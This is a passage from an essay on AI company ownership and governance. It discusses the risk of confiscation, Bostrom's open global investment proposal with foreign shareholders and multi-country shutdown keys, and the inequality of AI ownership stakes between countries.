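Even a friendly government run by people could take the shares back. Congress could abolish a public AI fund with an ordinary law, and citizens probably couldn't claim compensation because the shares would belong to the government. Individual accounts would be safer, because the government would have to compensate their owners for taking them. But if the courts accepted a levy of half the companies' shares as a tax, a later Congress could try the same tax on citizens' accounts. A constitutional amendment would protect the accounts better, but three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it. Alaska's constitution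 protects the principal of the state's fund in this way.

### Shareholders in many countries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants to deter governments from confiscating AI companies. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could transform the whole economy, under government safety rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world. Influential people at home and abroad would then lose money if the host government seized one of these companies. Companies that build expensive projects in unstable countries use a similar tactic when they bring in prominent local families as partners.

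Bostrom adds other protections. Governments would promise in laws and treaties not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively. The company would keep some data centres and copies of its models abroad, where other governments could seize them if the company's home government broke its promise. Several countries could also hold digital keys, so that data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four signals, any six could shut them down by withholding their signals.

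The keys are the part of this plan most likely to give anyone leverage, because their holders could stop production without a shareholder vote. Hostile governments could also use the keys to blackmail the host, and the host might remove the device as soon as it expected trouble.

The ordinary deterrent to confiscation, the threat of retaliation by other governments, could weaken as AI companies grow. Suppose foreigners own 40 per cent of a $1 trillion company, and other governments could retaliate by seizing $500 billion of the host country's assets. If the host took the foreigners' shares, it would gain $400 billion and lose $500 billion. If the company grew to $10 trillion and the assets open to retaliation didn't grow, the host would gain $4 trillion and still lose only $500 billion. A host can also target only some foreign owners. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion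 of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine, while most other foreign investors kept their property.

Bostrom's safeguards would also hinder a public stake. A treaty that forbade confiscatory taxes would protect any shares citizens already had, but if they had none, it would protect existing owners from a levy like the one in Sanders's bill. It might also rule out the repeated levies on new companies that would stop dilution. Citizens would need to get their shares and an exception for future levies before any such treaty took effect.

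Bostrom says he doesn't have great confidence in his proposal, which he considers close to the status quo. He intends it mainly for the years before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), after which he thinks governance may need to change fundamentally. He therefore doesn't offer it as a permanent way to secure human ownership.

### Countries without a stake

Supporters of national ownership might call a public fund fairer than a stock market, where rich people buy most of the shares. Bostrom replies that an American project would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population. Even if every American had an equal stake, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for shares that anyone can buy. Both are extremely unequal, and the difference would matter little to a farmer in Malawi, who would probably own nothing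 in either case. The comparison also leaves out votes, which founders could keep for themselves under Bostrom's plan.

Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, largely by giving underused workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines can replace workers. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly reflect what they earn from their capital. Natural resources wouldn't make up for a lack of capital, since they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

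Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people decide how to vote the shares. But 1 per cent of Anthropic cost about $15 billion at its listing, more than Malawi's economy produces in a year. A government could also regulate the AI products sold in its country, though a company might leave a small market.

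Bostrom thinks that if AI makes its owners unimaginably rich, one slightly generous investor might be able to provide for everyone alive. People in countries without a stake could then live very well. But they would have no votes in the company or in the country that regulates it, and nothing to threaten the investor with if the investor stopped giving.
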